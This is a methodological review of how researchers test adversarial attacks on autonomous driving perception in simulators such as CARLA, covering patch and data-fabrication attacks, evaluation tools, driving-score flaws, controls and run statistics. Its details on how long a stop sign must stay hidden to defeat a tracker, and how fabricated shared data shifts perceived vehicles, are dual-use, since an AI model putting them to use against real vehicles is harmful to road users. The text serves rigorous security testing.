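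Injecting errors directly into the detector's output doesn't test whether an attacker could cause them. A real patch may hide a sign at 20 metres, fail at 15 and work again at 10, while an injected error lasts as long as the tester wants. Some researchers make the errors more realistic by replaying detection rates measured on a real road. Side effects are harder to include. For example, a pattern that hides a stop sign might also make the detector report an object that isn't there, and deleting the sign from the list of detected objects wouldn't reproduce that.

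An agent that copes with a constant injected error will generally cope with a patch that causes a weaker version of the same error. However, a patch whose error changes at the right moments could do more harm, so the test does not set a strict upper limit on the harm a patch can cause.

### Messages from other vehicles

Some experimental cars share what they perceive, so one car can know about a pedestrian that only another car can see. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) reports that industry has tested this "collaborative perception" on roads, but warns that it makes the receiving car's perception depend on data from untrusted vehicles. A car that relies only on its own sensors is not exposed to attacks through shared data.

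In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026), the attacker controls one of the participating cars. The car has a valid identity, so checking who sent a message doesn't help. The attacker changes only this car's data and cannot intercept anyone else's messages.

The data an attacker must fabricate depends on what the cars share. If the cars exchange lists of detected objects, the attacker only needs to send a false position, which the researchers consider trivial. The researchers also consider sharing complete lidar scans impractical because it would take too much bandwidth, so they concentrate on cars that exchange feature maps, the intermediate results of a neural network. In this case, the attacker must find feature values that still have the desired effect after the victim's software combines them with data from honest cars.

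Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's perception model, but not how the victim tracks objects, predicts their movements or plans its path. Knowing the model is more plausible here than for a roadside patch, because cars that share feature maps typically run the same model, and the attacker can inspect the copy in the attacking car. The cars exchange data 10 to 20 times a second, so the researchers allow the attacker less than 50 milliseconds to compute each false message, without seeing what the other cars are sending at that moment. These limits make the test much stricter than one in which the simulator waits for the attacker.

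The attack shifts the apparent position of a real car near the victim by no more than half a metre per frame. Over several frames, these shifts may make the car appear to be moving into the victim's lane. The researchers tried this in CARLA and on recorded data.

The result of a test of this kind also depends on where the tester places the honest cars. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* proposes a defence that compares data from different vehicles. It can expose false data only if at least one honest car observes the affected area, so it will fail in any test that places no honest car there.

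The simplest way to program such an attack is to pass the false data straight to the victim's software. This skips the radio link, on which real messages may arrive late or not at all. Including the link requires a network simulator in addition to CARLA.

### Tools that standardise insertion

If research groups each write their own insertion code, their results may differ because of the code rather than the attacks. Several tools are meant to prevent this, but most cover only the perception model.

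*CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, describes a tool of the same name that generates sets of test images. The tool shows a patch on a roadside billboard or the back of a truck, places the car's camera at random positions within set limits, and saves each image with the correct answer from the simulator. It covers four tasks: labelling every pixel, detecting objects in 2D, detecting them in 3D, and estimating depth. The published sets include nine billboard scenes and one truck scene.

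CARLA-GeAR's most useful feature is its matched test sets. The same random seed produces the same 50 views with an optimised patch, with a random patch and with no patch. Any large, colourful rectangle may worsen a model's predictions a little, and without the random patch as a control, a tester could attribute this effect to the optimisation.

Nesti and colleagues import the finished patch into CARLA, where it is lit like any other object. In preliminary tests with five weather settings, including sunset and light rain, the weather had little influence on the attacks. Switching off the lighting may therefore not always be necessary. However, these patches were very large, at 3.7 by 7.4 metres, and the researchers did not test night, fog or heavy rain.

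The tool produces only component-level results, because the camera jumps between positions and nobody drives the car. Even these results can mislead, because the standard score for object detection fell only slightly in scenes where the patch had a visible effect. Nesti and colleagues conclude that researchers need better measures. They also acknowledge that CARLA's images differ from real ones and that its towns offer too little variety.

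CARLA-A3 does a similar job for traffic signs. In *Demo*, Lan, Choong and colleagues describe its five modules, which set the weather, generate the malicious texture, render it on the sign, run the object detector and calculate the scores. They demonstrated the toolkit by repeating one scene with patches from four attack methods, and then a scene with clean and malicious stop signs in different weather. The toolkit makes comparisons between patches quick and fair, but it also tests only the detector.

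A 2025 framework from Anagnostopoulos and colleagues adds the radio link that CARLA lacks. It connects CARLA to SUMO, which simulates traffic, and to Artery, which simulates messages between vehicles. Artery controls the timing. At each step, Artery advances SUMO, the framework copies the vehicles' positions between SUMO and CARLA, and Artery sends short messages giving each vehicle's position and speed. A single configuration file sets up all three simulators and the attack.

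The framework can add, move or remove lidar points, falsify positions and speeds in messages, and give a vehicle a false GPS position. It can also simulate a Sybil attack, in which one sender pretends to be several vehicles that don't exist. Since it can send its data as ROS 2 messages, it could in principle supply input to a complete driving agent.

But the published evaluation so far covers much less than this. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues recorded five minutes of simulated driving and ran one lidar detector on the altered scans. Moving the points by up to 10 centimetres reduced the detector's accuracy score to about 73% of its normal value, and removing 1% of the points reduced it to about 92%. The paper doesn't report results for the message attacks or whether the attacks affected driving.

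PASS, the platform that Shen and colleagues proposed after their survey, is the only one of these tools whose designers published system-level results with it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *PASS*, also presented it as a simulation-based prototype. It has three interfaces for attacks:

- The physical-world interface loads flat or three-dimensional objects into the scene at any location.
- The sensor interface changes sensor data in the bridge between the simulator and the driving system.
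- The cyber-layer interface adds or replaces parts of the driving system, for example by exchanging a model for one with a hidden backdoor.

Testers can also add defences through the sensor and cyber-layer interfaces, such as a filter for camera images in the same place as an attack on them. The driving system can be Apollo, Autoware or a simpler modular pipeline that the tester assembles in a text file. PASS also lets testers use real vehicles instead of the simulator, and newer platforms such as *MetAdv* (2025) combine virtual and physical testing.

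PASS has no separate interface for messages from other vehicles, although its cyber-layer interface could probably handle them. A bigger drawback for new studies is that the prototype runs on the discontinued SVL simulator. The division into three interfaces would work just as well in CARLA, where the texture function, the code that passes sensor data to the agent, and the agent's own components offer the same access.

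## Scoring a run and comparing attacked with benign runs

After an attacked run, the tester has to judge whether the attack made the driving worse, using a record of where the car went and what it hit. The Leaderboard condenses this record into a driving score for each route, but CARLA's developers designed the score to rank driving agents. In an attack test, a crash can score no worse than a harmless stop, and an attack can even raise the score.

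### How the Leaderboard calculates the driving score

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* defines the score for one route as

driving score = *R* × *P*

*R* is route completion, the percentage of the route's distance that the agent covers. *P* is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction:

*P* = ∏ⱼ (*p*ⱼ)^*n*ⱼ

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of infractions of type *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the coefficient for that type: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for running a stop sign. An agent that completes 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6 out of 100.

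The Leaderboard's penalty deducts any distance driven off the road, so that distance adds nothing to the score. If a patch steers the car along the pavement for 10 metres of a 1,000-metre route and the car hits nothing, the score falls by only about 1 point. Some events, such as straying more than 30 metres from the route or taking no action for 180 simulated seconds, end the route early but carry no separate penalty. They lower the score only by reducing route completion.

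The Leaderboard reports the mean score over a set of routes. If an attack cuts the score on one of ten routes from 100 to 50 and the other nine stay at 100, the mean falls only to 95, so a tester should also report the attacked route's score separately.

The results file is often more useful than the score because it lists the infractions with their positions on the map, so a tester can check whether the car ran a red light next to the patch or a kilometre further on. The file also gives infractions per kilometre, but this rate is misleading when an attack ends the drive early. One collision in a drive of 200 metres counts as five per kilometre. The sample file in CARLA's documentation shows a penalty of 0.8 for a single red light, which doesn't match the published coefficient of 0.70, so testers should check the formula in the code they run.

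### What changed in Leaderboard 2.0 and 2.1

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps the product and the five coefficients and adds three infractions. The example therefore still scores 33.6. Version 2.1 replaces the product with a different formula:

*P* = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ *c*ⱼ × *n*ⱼ)

The coefficients *c*ⱼ are also new. A larger coefficient now means a harsher penalty, whereas in the older versions a smaller one did.

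| Infraction | 1.0 (*p*) | 2.0 (*p*) | 2.1 (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | – | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Exceeding a scenario's 4-minute limit | – | 0.70 | 0.40 |
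| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | – | up to 0.70 | up to 0.40 |

In version 2.1, the penalty in the example is 1 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476, so the score is 80 × 0.476 = 38.1. This is 4.5 points higher than the score for the same drive under the earlier formula.

The two formulas give nearly the same score for a single infraction. One vehicle collision multiplies the score by 0.60 under the old formula and by 0.59 under the new one, and one stop-sign violation multiplies it by 0.80 under both. The scores differ more as infractions accumulate. An agent that completes the route with five vehicle collisions scores 7.8 under the old formula and 22.2 under the new one.

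The CARLA team changed the formula because participants had learned to end a run early. Under the product formula, penalties from driving further could lower the score by more than the extra distance raised it. For example, an agent that hits one vehicle in each fifth of the route has 12.0 points after 20% of the route and 14.4 after 40%, but only 7.8 at the end. Under the 2.1 formula, it has 16.7 points after 40% and 22.2 at the end, so it gains by continuing. The team calls the new penalty linear, although only the sum in the denominator is linear and the penalty is a reciprocal.

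### What the driving score hides in an attack test

The early-stopping problem affects attack tests too. Suppose a patch makes the agent in the last example stop permanently after 40% of the route. Under the old formula, the attacked run scores 14.4 and the benign run 7.8, so the attack appears to have improved the driving. New attack studies still use the old formula, including the one by Sahu and colleagues.

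Even with the new formula, a dangerous stop and a harmless one can score alike. If a patch makes the car stop for good halfway along the route and nobody hits it, the score is 50, whether the car stopped beside a quiet kerb or in the fast lane of a motorway. A car that completes the whole route but runs over a pedestrian also scores 50, in every version of the Leaderboard. The score doesn't depend on impact speed either, so a scrape in a car park counts as much as a collision at 50 mph.

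An attack may also slow the car without stopping it. Version 1.0 doesn't penalize this unless the route times out. The later versions do, but only each time the car completes a quarter of the route, so a car that doesn't finish a quarter isn't penalized for driving slowly in it.

An attack that adds one collision barely changes the score if the agent already has five in its benign run. Under the old formula, the first vehicle collision on a completed route lowers the score by 40 points, but the sixth lowers it by only about 3, because the score has already fallen to 7.8. The new formula doesn't help much here, since the sixth collision still lowers the score by about 3 points.

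Some studies instead report the percentage by which the score falls. With the old formula, this works quite well for a single route, because one extra vehicle collision always removes 40% of the remaining score. With the new formula, the same collision removes 41% of a perfect score but only 13% of the score of a run that already has five collisions. An attack may therefore look weaker because the tester chose a worse agent. With either formula, the best remedy is to choose routes that the agent normally completes without infractions and to publish *R*, *P* and the list of infractions along with the score.

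### More direct measures of harm

An attacker who hides a stop sign wants the car to cross the stop line, and the tester can count exactly that. Four measures come closer than the driving score to what attackers want:

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | Share of runs with at least one collision | Depends on whether anyone is in the way |
| Stop-line violation rate | Share of runs in which the car crosses the line without stopping | Counts an empty junction like a busy one |
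| Lane deviation | Sideways distance from the lane centre, in metres | Also rises when the car swerves for a good reason |
| Time to collision | Distance to another road user divided by the closing speed | Has no finite value when the gap is not closing |

Sahu and colleagues report lane deviation as well as the driving score, and calculate it at every simulation step. Lane deviation suits steering attacks because it shows a car drifting towards the oncoming lane even if the car recovers before hitting anything. A short swerve can have little effect on the average over a whole route, so the maximum is worth reporting too.

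Time to collision is useful for scoring near misses. A car travelling at 13.4 metres per second towards a stationary vehicle 20 metres away has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. If the vehicle ahead is moving at the same speed as the car, the gap stays constant and no collision is predicted. When a patch triggers needless braking, the danger usually comes from behind, so the tester should also calculate time to collision for the vehicle behind the car.

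Distances and times also give more information per run. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that collisions are fairly rare in CARLA tests, so testers must learn as much as possible from a few runs. Suppose the car stops 4 metres before the line in benign runs and half a metre before it in attacked runs. The violation rate is zero in both, but the stopping distances show that the attack delayed the braking and that a slightly higher speed might have led to a violation. They don't show that the attack caused harm, so a study should report the violation rate too.

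### What a score on recorded scenes can and cannot show

NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recordings of real driving, is an open-loop test with a detailed score. A planner receives the camera images from a recorded moment and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The scoring software checks that path for collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction, short times to collision, poor comfort and lack of progress. It combines the results into the PDM score, which runs from 0 to 1. The benchmark is non-reactive, meaning that other road users move as they did in the recording, whatever the planner proposes. The planner also receives no new images from positions along its proposed path.

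*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) used NAVSIM to test attacks on four end-to-end driving models. Each model has a fixed set of up to 16,384 candidate paths, and a neural network rates every candidate using the camera images. The model picks the path with the highest rating, without a separate safety check. A safe path and a dangerous one may have similar ratings, so a small change in the image can make the model pick the dangerous one.

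The researchers assumed full access to the models. For the physical version of the attack, they optimised a single patch for each model and pasted it into the recorded images, where it covered half the outline of a nearby vehicle. They also tested a patch with a random pattern. These are the results across the driving logs:

| Model | Collisions without patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch | "Attack success", random patch | "Attack success", optimised patch |
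|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 44.8% | 68.7% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 41.8% | 52.2% |

The collision columns show why a test needs both comparisons. GTRS-DP has a collision rate of 9.3% without any patch and 10.7% with the optimised patch, so the patch adds only 1.4 percentage points. For DiffusionDrive, the optimised patch raises the rate about tenfold, while the random patch has only a small effect, so most of the increase must come from the optimisation.

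The "attack success" columns are much less informative. A random pattern succeeds about half the time, probably because the measure counts any fall in the PDM score, however small. On GTRS-Aug, a random patch had a success rate of 47.8%, compared with 50.8% for the optimised patch. In a test on a single driving log, a random patch lowered GTRS-Aug's score by just 0.01% and still received a success rate of 100%.

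The single-log test also shows the risk of relying on small samples. All its collision rates are multiples of 8.33%, which suggests that the log contained 12 scenes. If so, DiffusionDrive's path led to a collision in two scenes without a patch, three with the random patch and four with the optimised one. Bouzidi and colleagues write that the random patch left the collision rates of all four models unchanged, but their table shows a higher rate for DiffusionDrive with the random patch than without a patch.

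The highest collision rates in the study come from digital noise rather than a patch. The attacker recomputes this noise for each frame of the front camera. GTRS-DP's collision rate reaches 50.7% in the main comparison and 70.9% in a further test with a variant of the attack. The paper's conclusion gives an upper figure of 60.4%, but in the main comparison this is the share of scenes in which GTRS-DP left the drivable area.

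These tests reliably show that an altered image changes the path a model proposes, and they can cover many real scenes with little computation. Optimising a patch took 10 to 15 minutes on one ordinary graphics card. But a "collision" here means the car would hit something if it followed the proposed path while everyone else moved as recorded. Like any open-loop result, it cannot show whether the car would recover. It also doesn't account for the other driver, who might brake, or for the patch looking larger as the car gets closer, which could make the error worse.

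### The controls that a causal claim needs

The first control is a benign run with the same route, weather, traffic and agent. It should contain the ordinary object, such as a clean stop sign, because an agent may ignore even clean stop signs, in which case the patch can't make its behaviour worse.

A second control run uses a random patch of the same size in the same place, as in CARLA-GeAR's matched test sets. This separates the effect of the optimisation from that of covering part of the sign. If the random patch works just as well, the agent has a problem with dirty or damaged signs, and a defence against optimised patterns won't solve it. For attacks on sensor data, the equivalent control is random noise of the same strength.

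In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin distinguish intended randomness, such as simulated drivers choosing manoeuvres at random, from unintended variation caused by the simulator's software. A tester can control the intended kind with a seed, a starting number that makes the random-number generator repeat the same sequence. Each attacked run should therefore have a benign run with the same seed. Both runs then start the same, but the attack can still change the surrounding traffic. Once the attacked car brakes, the cars behind it brake too, and the traffic at the next junction may be quite different.

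Several routes are necessary because a patch's effect may depend on the curve, background and sun angle of one particular approach. Sahu and colleagues tested their attacks on a single 1,130-metre route in Town 1, so their results can't show how much the effect varies between streets.

The benign runs also have to put the same load on the computer as the attacked runs. In an attacked run, extra software may use the graphics card that renders the scene to alter every image. Heavy load can make CARLA's results vary more, so it is safer to run this software in the benign runs too, with its effect set to zero.

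### How much identical runs differ

Two runs in CARLA can end differently even with the same seed and no attack. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the needs of video games. A game engine has to respond quickly, so it divides its calculations among many processor cores and doesn't guarantee the order in which they finish. Rounding errors depend on that order, so they can vary between runs. Players don't notice such differences, but a car in a test may pass a cyclist a few centimetres closer than before.

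The researchers ran six scenarios at a T-junction 1,000 times each in CARLA 0.9.6, in synchronous mode with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. They measured how far the positions of vehicles and pedestrians spread around their average path, and took the largest standard deviation in each scenario. They considered a standard deviation of up to 1 centimetre acceptable.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all runs | Before any collision, at no more than 75% load |
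|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles collide | 31 cm | 1.0 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Vehicle hits pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without collision | practically zero | practically zero |

The largest deviations came after collisions and on a heavily loaded computer. Chance and colleagues therefore suggest ending a test at the first collision. The Leaderboard instead lets the agent drive on and counts later infractions, so part of the driving score comes from the least repeatable part of the run. Attack studies can avoid the problem by reporting the first infraction separately.

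Rare deviations are easy to miss. In a pilot test, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, while the other three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. A tester who had stopped after 100 runs would probably have missed all three and called the simulation deterministic.

The vehicles in these scenarios followed fixed waypoints and had no cameras or neural networks. A complete driving agent can amplify small differences, because a slightly different position leads to a slightly different image, and the model may respond with a different command. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) studies this with complete agents and calls a test flaky if it passes in some repetitions and fails in others. In one example, a CARLA car controlled by Pylot, a modular pipeline, avoided a bicycle in one run and hit it in another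 that started from the same scene. In another, a car controlled by CARLA's simple built-in driving program left the road for no apparent reason, entered a car park and crashed into a building. If that scene had contained a patch, the crash would have looked like a successful attack.

Across five combinations of simulator and driving system, between 1% and 74% of the tests were flaky, depending on the combination and the safety requirement. CARLA produced fewer flaky tests than BeamNG, the other simulator, and Pylot produced considerably fewer than Transfuser, an end-to-end driving model. Sahu and colleagues also attacked Transfuser, so flakiness may help explain some irregular scores in their study.

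CARLA has become more deterministic since version 0.9.6, but repeated runs can still differ. Osikowicz and colleagues ran the 220 short Bench2Drive routes in CARLA 0.9.15 with TransFuser++, a successor of Transfuser, and no attack, and 43.6% of the scenarios were flaky. The ban on hitting other vehicles was among the requirements most affected, and it is also among those that matter most in attack studies. Runs already differed noticeably within the first ten seconds, so starting the car close to the patch should help a little by giving differences less time to grow.

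Other simulators can produce far fewer flaky scenarios, though the tests are not necessarily comparable. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, Osikowicz and colleagues found only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000, but they used a much simpler agent without cameras. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1% to 5% flaky cases in another set of simulated tests, which the researchers then discarded. In an attack study, it is better to keep flaky scenarios and repeat them more often, because they are often the ones in which the car only just stops in time, and a weak attack is most likely to have an effect there.

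Testers should also run every condition the same number of times, or compare failure rates instead of counts. Amini and colleagues compared a search that ran each test once with one that repeated each test and kept the worst result. The second search found between 12 and 888 more failures, depending on the set-up. A tester who repeats an attacked scenario until the car crashes, but runs the benign scenario only once, will get the same kind of increase in failures and may attribute it to the patch.

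### How many runs are enough

Suppose a car fails a scenario in 20% of runs, with or without an adversarial patch, and a tester does one benign run and one attacked run. The chance that the benign run passes and the attacked run fails is 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, so about one useless patch in six would look like a working attack. Repeating the runs reduces this risk, but a few runs still leave considerable uncertainty.

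An attack that causes no violation in 10 runs may still work in up to about a quarter of all runs. If the true probability of a violation is *p* in each run, the chance of seeing none in 10 is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. This is the upper limit on *p* at the usual one-sided 95% confidence level. Similarly, an attack that works in 3 runs out of 3 has a reported success rate of 100% but may work in little more than a third of all runs. The chance of three successes is *p*³, which is 5% when *p* is about 37%, the lower limit at the same confidence level.

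| Result | True rate compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 violations in 3 runs | up to 63% |
| 0 violations in 10 runs | up to 26% |
| 0 violations in 30 runs | up to 10% |
| 0 violations in 59 runs | up to 5% |
| 3 violations in 3 runs | at least 37% |
| 10 violations in 10 runs | at least 74% |

Ruling out a violation rate above 1% takes 299 runs with no violations, and claims about a fleet's safety need far more evidence.

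Adding benign runs also reduces the uncertainty. Suppose the car violates the rule in 3 of 3 attacked runs and in none of 3 benign runs. If the patch made no difference, the three violations would be equally likely to fall on any three of the six runs. There are 20 such combinations, so the chance that all three fall on the attacked runs is 1 in 20. With 10 benign runs instead of 3, and still no benign violations, the chance drops to 1 in 286. The extra benign runs need no new patch or further optimisation, so they are one of the easiest ways to strengthen an attack study. With 10 runs of each kind and no benign violations, at least 4 attacked runs must end in a violation for the chance to fall below 5%.

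If the attacked and benign runs share seeds, the tester can also compare them in pairs, counting only the pairs whose outcomes differ. If five pairs differ and the attacked run is worse in all five, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 32.

All these figures are valid only if the runs, or the pairs, are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help to predict the next. Simulated runs often aren't independent. If the simulator were deterministic, 10 repetitions with the same settings would produce the same run each time and count as only one result. To get new information, the tester has to vary something, such as the seed, starting position, speed or light. Consecutive camera frames are even less independent than runs, so a test with 500 frames doesn't have a sample size of 500.

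Repeated runs on the same route may not be independent. Suppose a tester runs an attack 10 times on each of 5 routes and sees no violation. If all 50 runs were independent, the upper limit on the true violation rate would be about 6%. But if the 10 runs on each route nearly always end the same way, the test contains little more than 5 independent results, and the limit rises to about 45%. A tester limited to 50 runs can learn more about how the attack works on streets in general by using more routes with fewer repetitions on each.

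## Why a misread frame often leaves the driving unchanged

A car may still stop at the line even when a patch hides the stop sign in more than half of the camera frames. In a modular pipeline, this is mainly because the software keeps an object in memory for a while after the detector loses it, and because it only needs to detect the sign by the time the car has to start braking. How much this protects the car depends on its speed, the software's settings and the distances at which the attack works.

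### From the detector to the brakes

Suppose the detector misses the stop sign in a single frame. The next stage is the tracker, which keeps a record, called a track, of each object's position and velocity. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the usual design. For each new frame, a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining predictions with noisy measurements, predicts where each tracked object should appear. The tracker matches these predictions with the new detections, usually by how much their boxes overlap, and corrects the tracks. If no detection matches the stop sign, the tracker continues with the prediction alone, so the planner still receives a stop sign in roughly the right place.

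Two thresholds control this memory. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in *H* consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes the track after *R* consecutive frames without a match. Jia and colleagues cite a recommendation to set *H* to 0.2 seconds' worth of frames and *R* to 2 seconds' worth, or 4 and 40 frames at 20 frames a second.

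The planner works from the tracks. In the pipeline that Shen and colleagues built for PASS, the planner calculates the distance the car needs to stop at a comfortable deceleration of 3.4 m/s², and starts braking when a tracked stop sign is that close. If the track disappears while the car is slowing down, the planner speeds up again. The controller then carries out the plan.

Even an error that gets through all these stages may have little effect if it lasts only one frame. If the car is braking at 6 m/s² and a wrong command releases the brake for 0.05 seconds, the car ends up 0.3 m/s faster than it should be, and the next command can correct this. This holds for driving agents without a tracker too, and some CARLA agents have rules that override implausible outputs.

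### How long the sign has to stay hidden

The minimum braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the car's speed and *a* its strongest deceleration. At 30 mph and 6 m/s², it is about 15 metres. If the tracker is already tracking the sign, an attacker must get the track deleted before the car is that close to the line. With *R* = 40, the detector has to miss the sign in 40 consecutive frames, which takes 2 seconds at 20 frames a second. The car covers about 27 metres in that time, so the misses have to start by the time it is about 42 metres from the line.

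Missed detections in the last 15 metres come too late to help the attacker. Braking to a stop from there takes 2.2 seconds, and the track lasts for the first 2 of those seconds even if the detector never finds the sign again. By then, the car is moving at 1.4 m/s and is 17 centimetres from stopping. With gentler braking, at 3.4 m/s², the stop takes 3.9 seconds, so the track could expire with about 6 metres to go, and a planner like the one in PASS would then speed up again.

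The distances grow quickly with speed. This table assumes *R* = 40 at 20 frames a second, and that the attacker wants the track deleted before braking starts:

| Speed | Travel in 40 frames | Braking distance at 6 m/s² | Misses must start at | Braking distance at 3.4 m/s² | Misses must start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 9 m | 2 m | 11 m | 3 m | 12 m |
| 15 mph | 13 m | 4 m | 17 m | 7 m | 20 m |
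| 20 mph | 18 m | 7 m | 25 m | 12 m | 30 m |
| 25 mph | 22 m | 10 m | 33 m | 18 m | 41 m |
| 30 mph | 27 m | 15 m | 42 m | 26 m | 53 m |

A high per-frame success rate doesn't guarantee such a long streak of misses. If misses were independent, an attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames would hide it for 40 frames in a row, in a given stretch of 40, with a probability of 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Even at a 98% success rate, the probability would be only about 45%. For a system with 30 frames a second and *R* = 60, Jia and colleagues estimate that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate of over 98%, which no published attack had reached at the time. They probably arrived at this figure because 59 misses out of 60, or 98.3%, aren't enough to delete the track.

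These probabilities apply only to a track that already exists. If the attack hides the sign in 90% of frames from the start, the detector will rarely find it four times in a row, because the chance for any four frames is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Without four detections in a row, the tracker never creates a track, and the car drives through. A tracker therefore helps mainly against attacks that fail for at least a short part of the approach.

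Real misses are correlated. The sign's size, angle and lighting barely change in the twentieth of a second between frames, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Suppose the detector misses the sign in 45 of 50 frames, which gives the attack a per-frame success rate of 90%. If the five detections come in the first five frames, the tracker creates a track and deletes it 40 frames later. If they are spread evenly through the 50 frames, an existing track survives, because there are never more than about nine misses in a row.

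### Phantom objects and longer memories

The same thresholds give much less protection against phantom objects. An appearing attack needs only *H* successes in a row, and the phantom then stays in memory for up to *R* frames. If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each frame, four successes in a row take 30 frames on average, or 1.5 seconds. A hiding attack with the same success rate would take about 3,500 years of driving to cause 40 misses in a row.

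Some commercial cars keep signs in memory for even longer. Wang and colleagues' later study of commercial sign recognition found that systems commonly stored a detected sign and its location until the car had passed it, however long that took. An attack that hides a sign from such a system has to succeed at every moment when a detection could enter the memory, but a phantom sign has to be detected only once. With ten independent moments, an attack that hides the sign with 90% probability at each would succeed overall 35% of the time, while a phantom detected with 10% probability at each would succeed 65% of the time.

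Wang and colleagues developed new success measures that account for this memory and applied them to earlier attacks. The success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% on the usual measures to 6.6% or less on the new ones, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

### Three stop-sign attacks in PASS

Shen and colleagues tested three published stop-sign attacks in PASS to find out how much of this protection carries over to driving. ShapeShifter and Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2) appeared as patterns on the simulated sign. The researchers could not reproduce the third attack, Seeing Isn't Believing (SIB), so they made the detector miss the sign at random, using the success rates its inventors had published for each distance. In each test, the car drove along a straight city road towards a stop sign at a junction. The researchers used 45 combinations of speed,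 light and weather, with speeds from 10 to 30 mph, but didn't vary the light and weather for SIB. The tracker used *H* = 4 and *R* = 40.

ShapeShifter hid the stop sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 metres, but it caused violations only at 10 mph. RP2 and SIB caused none at any speed. At 10 mph, ShapeShifter made the car drive through without stopping in every run with two of the three versions of the pipeline. With the third, the car always stopped, most likely because that version also took stop sign positions from a map, which a patch cannot change.

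The distances in the table above help explain the result. At 25 mph in midday sun, ShapeShifter hid the sign in all frames within 10 metres, but in only 69% of frames within 30 metres. The detector must therefore have found the sign in most frames between 20 and 30 metres, which was enough to create or maintain a track. To delete the track before braking started, the detector would have had to start missing the sign at about 41 metres. At 10 mph, it only had to start missing the sign at about 12 metres, close to where the attack became reliable.

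Shen and colleagues also calculated the highest success rate in any 50 consecutive frames, to capture long streaks. ShapeShifter scored at least 97% at every speed, and often 100%. Fifty misses in a row should outlast a 40-frame memory, yet the car still stopped at 15 mph and above. The streaks probably came when the car was already stopping or standing at the line, because a slow car records many frames from close up. Reporting where a streak begins, as well as its length, would therefore be useful.

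### Replaying real detection rates

The patterns in PASS were mostly simulated images, and a real printed sign might behave differently. Wang and colleagues' 2023 study therefore measured the detection rates on a real road. They printed full-size stop signs with published attack patterns, put them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from 45 to 4 metres away on sunny days. They split this distance into nine ranges and ran the detectors on at least 400 frames from each.

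The researchers then had a car approach a stop sign in simulation. They took the sign's true position from the simulator and either passed it to the tracker or dropped it at random, using the attack's measured success rate at that distance. If an attack had hidden the real sign in 60% of frames in one distance range, they dropped 60% of the simulated detections there. The rest of the pipeline was a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Apollo and standard controllers. They ran each combination of attack and speed 10 times, from different starting positions.

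The five combinations of attack and detector had per-frame success rates from 5.2% to 71.2%. None caused a stop-line violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph in cases where the car stopped for a clean sign under the same conditions. For the attacks that the researchers later redesigned, the detailed results cover only six of the nine combinations of attack and speed. The researchers included only cases in which the car never crossed the line when the sign was clean, so it must have done so at least once in each of the other three.

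The highest success rate also overstates the patch's effect. It comes from RP2 on YOLOv2, an older object detector in the widely used YOLO family, and is the plain average over the nine distance ranges. The clean sign's miss rate, averaged the same way, is 66.4%, because YOLOv2 never detected that sign beyond 20 metres. The patch therefore added less than 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one.

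Most of the printed signs in this study failed because they stopped working as the car got closer, whereas ShapeShifter failed in PASS because it worked only near the sign. For example, SIB hid the sign from YOLOv3 in about 62% of frames between 20 and 25 metres, but in fewer than 10% between 15 and 20 metres. A car with a braking distance of 15 metres therefore still had time to detect the sign and stop.

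Replaying the misses at random probably makes hiding attacks that work in most but not all frames look weaker than they are, because it breaks up the long streaks of misses that would cause the tracker to delete a track. It makes no difference when the detector finds the sign in nearly every frame, as SIB's target detector did just before the braking point. The zero-violation result is therefore fairly convincing for SIB, although 10 runs without a violation can't rule out a moderate violation rate.

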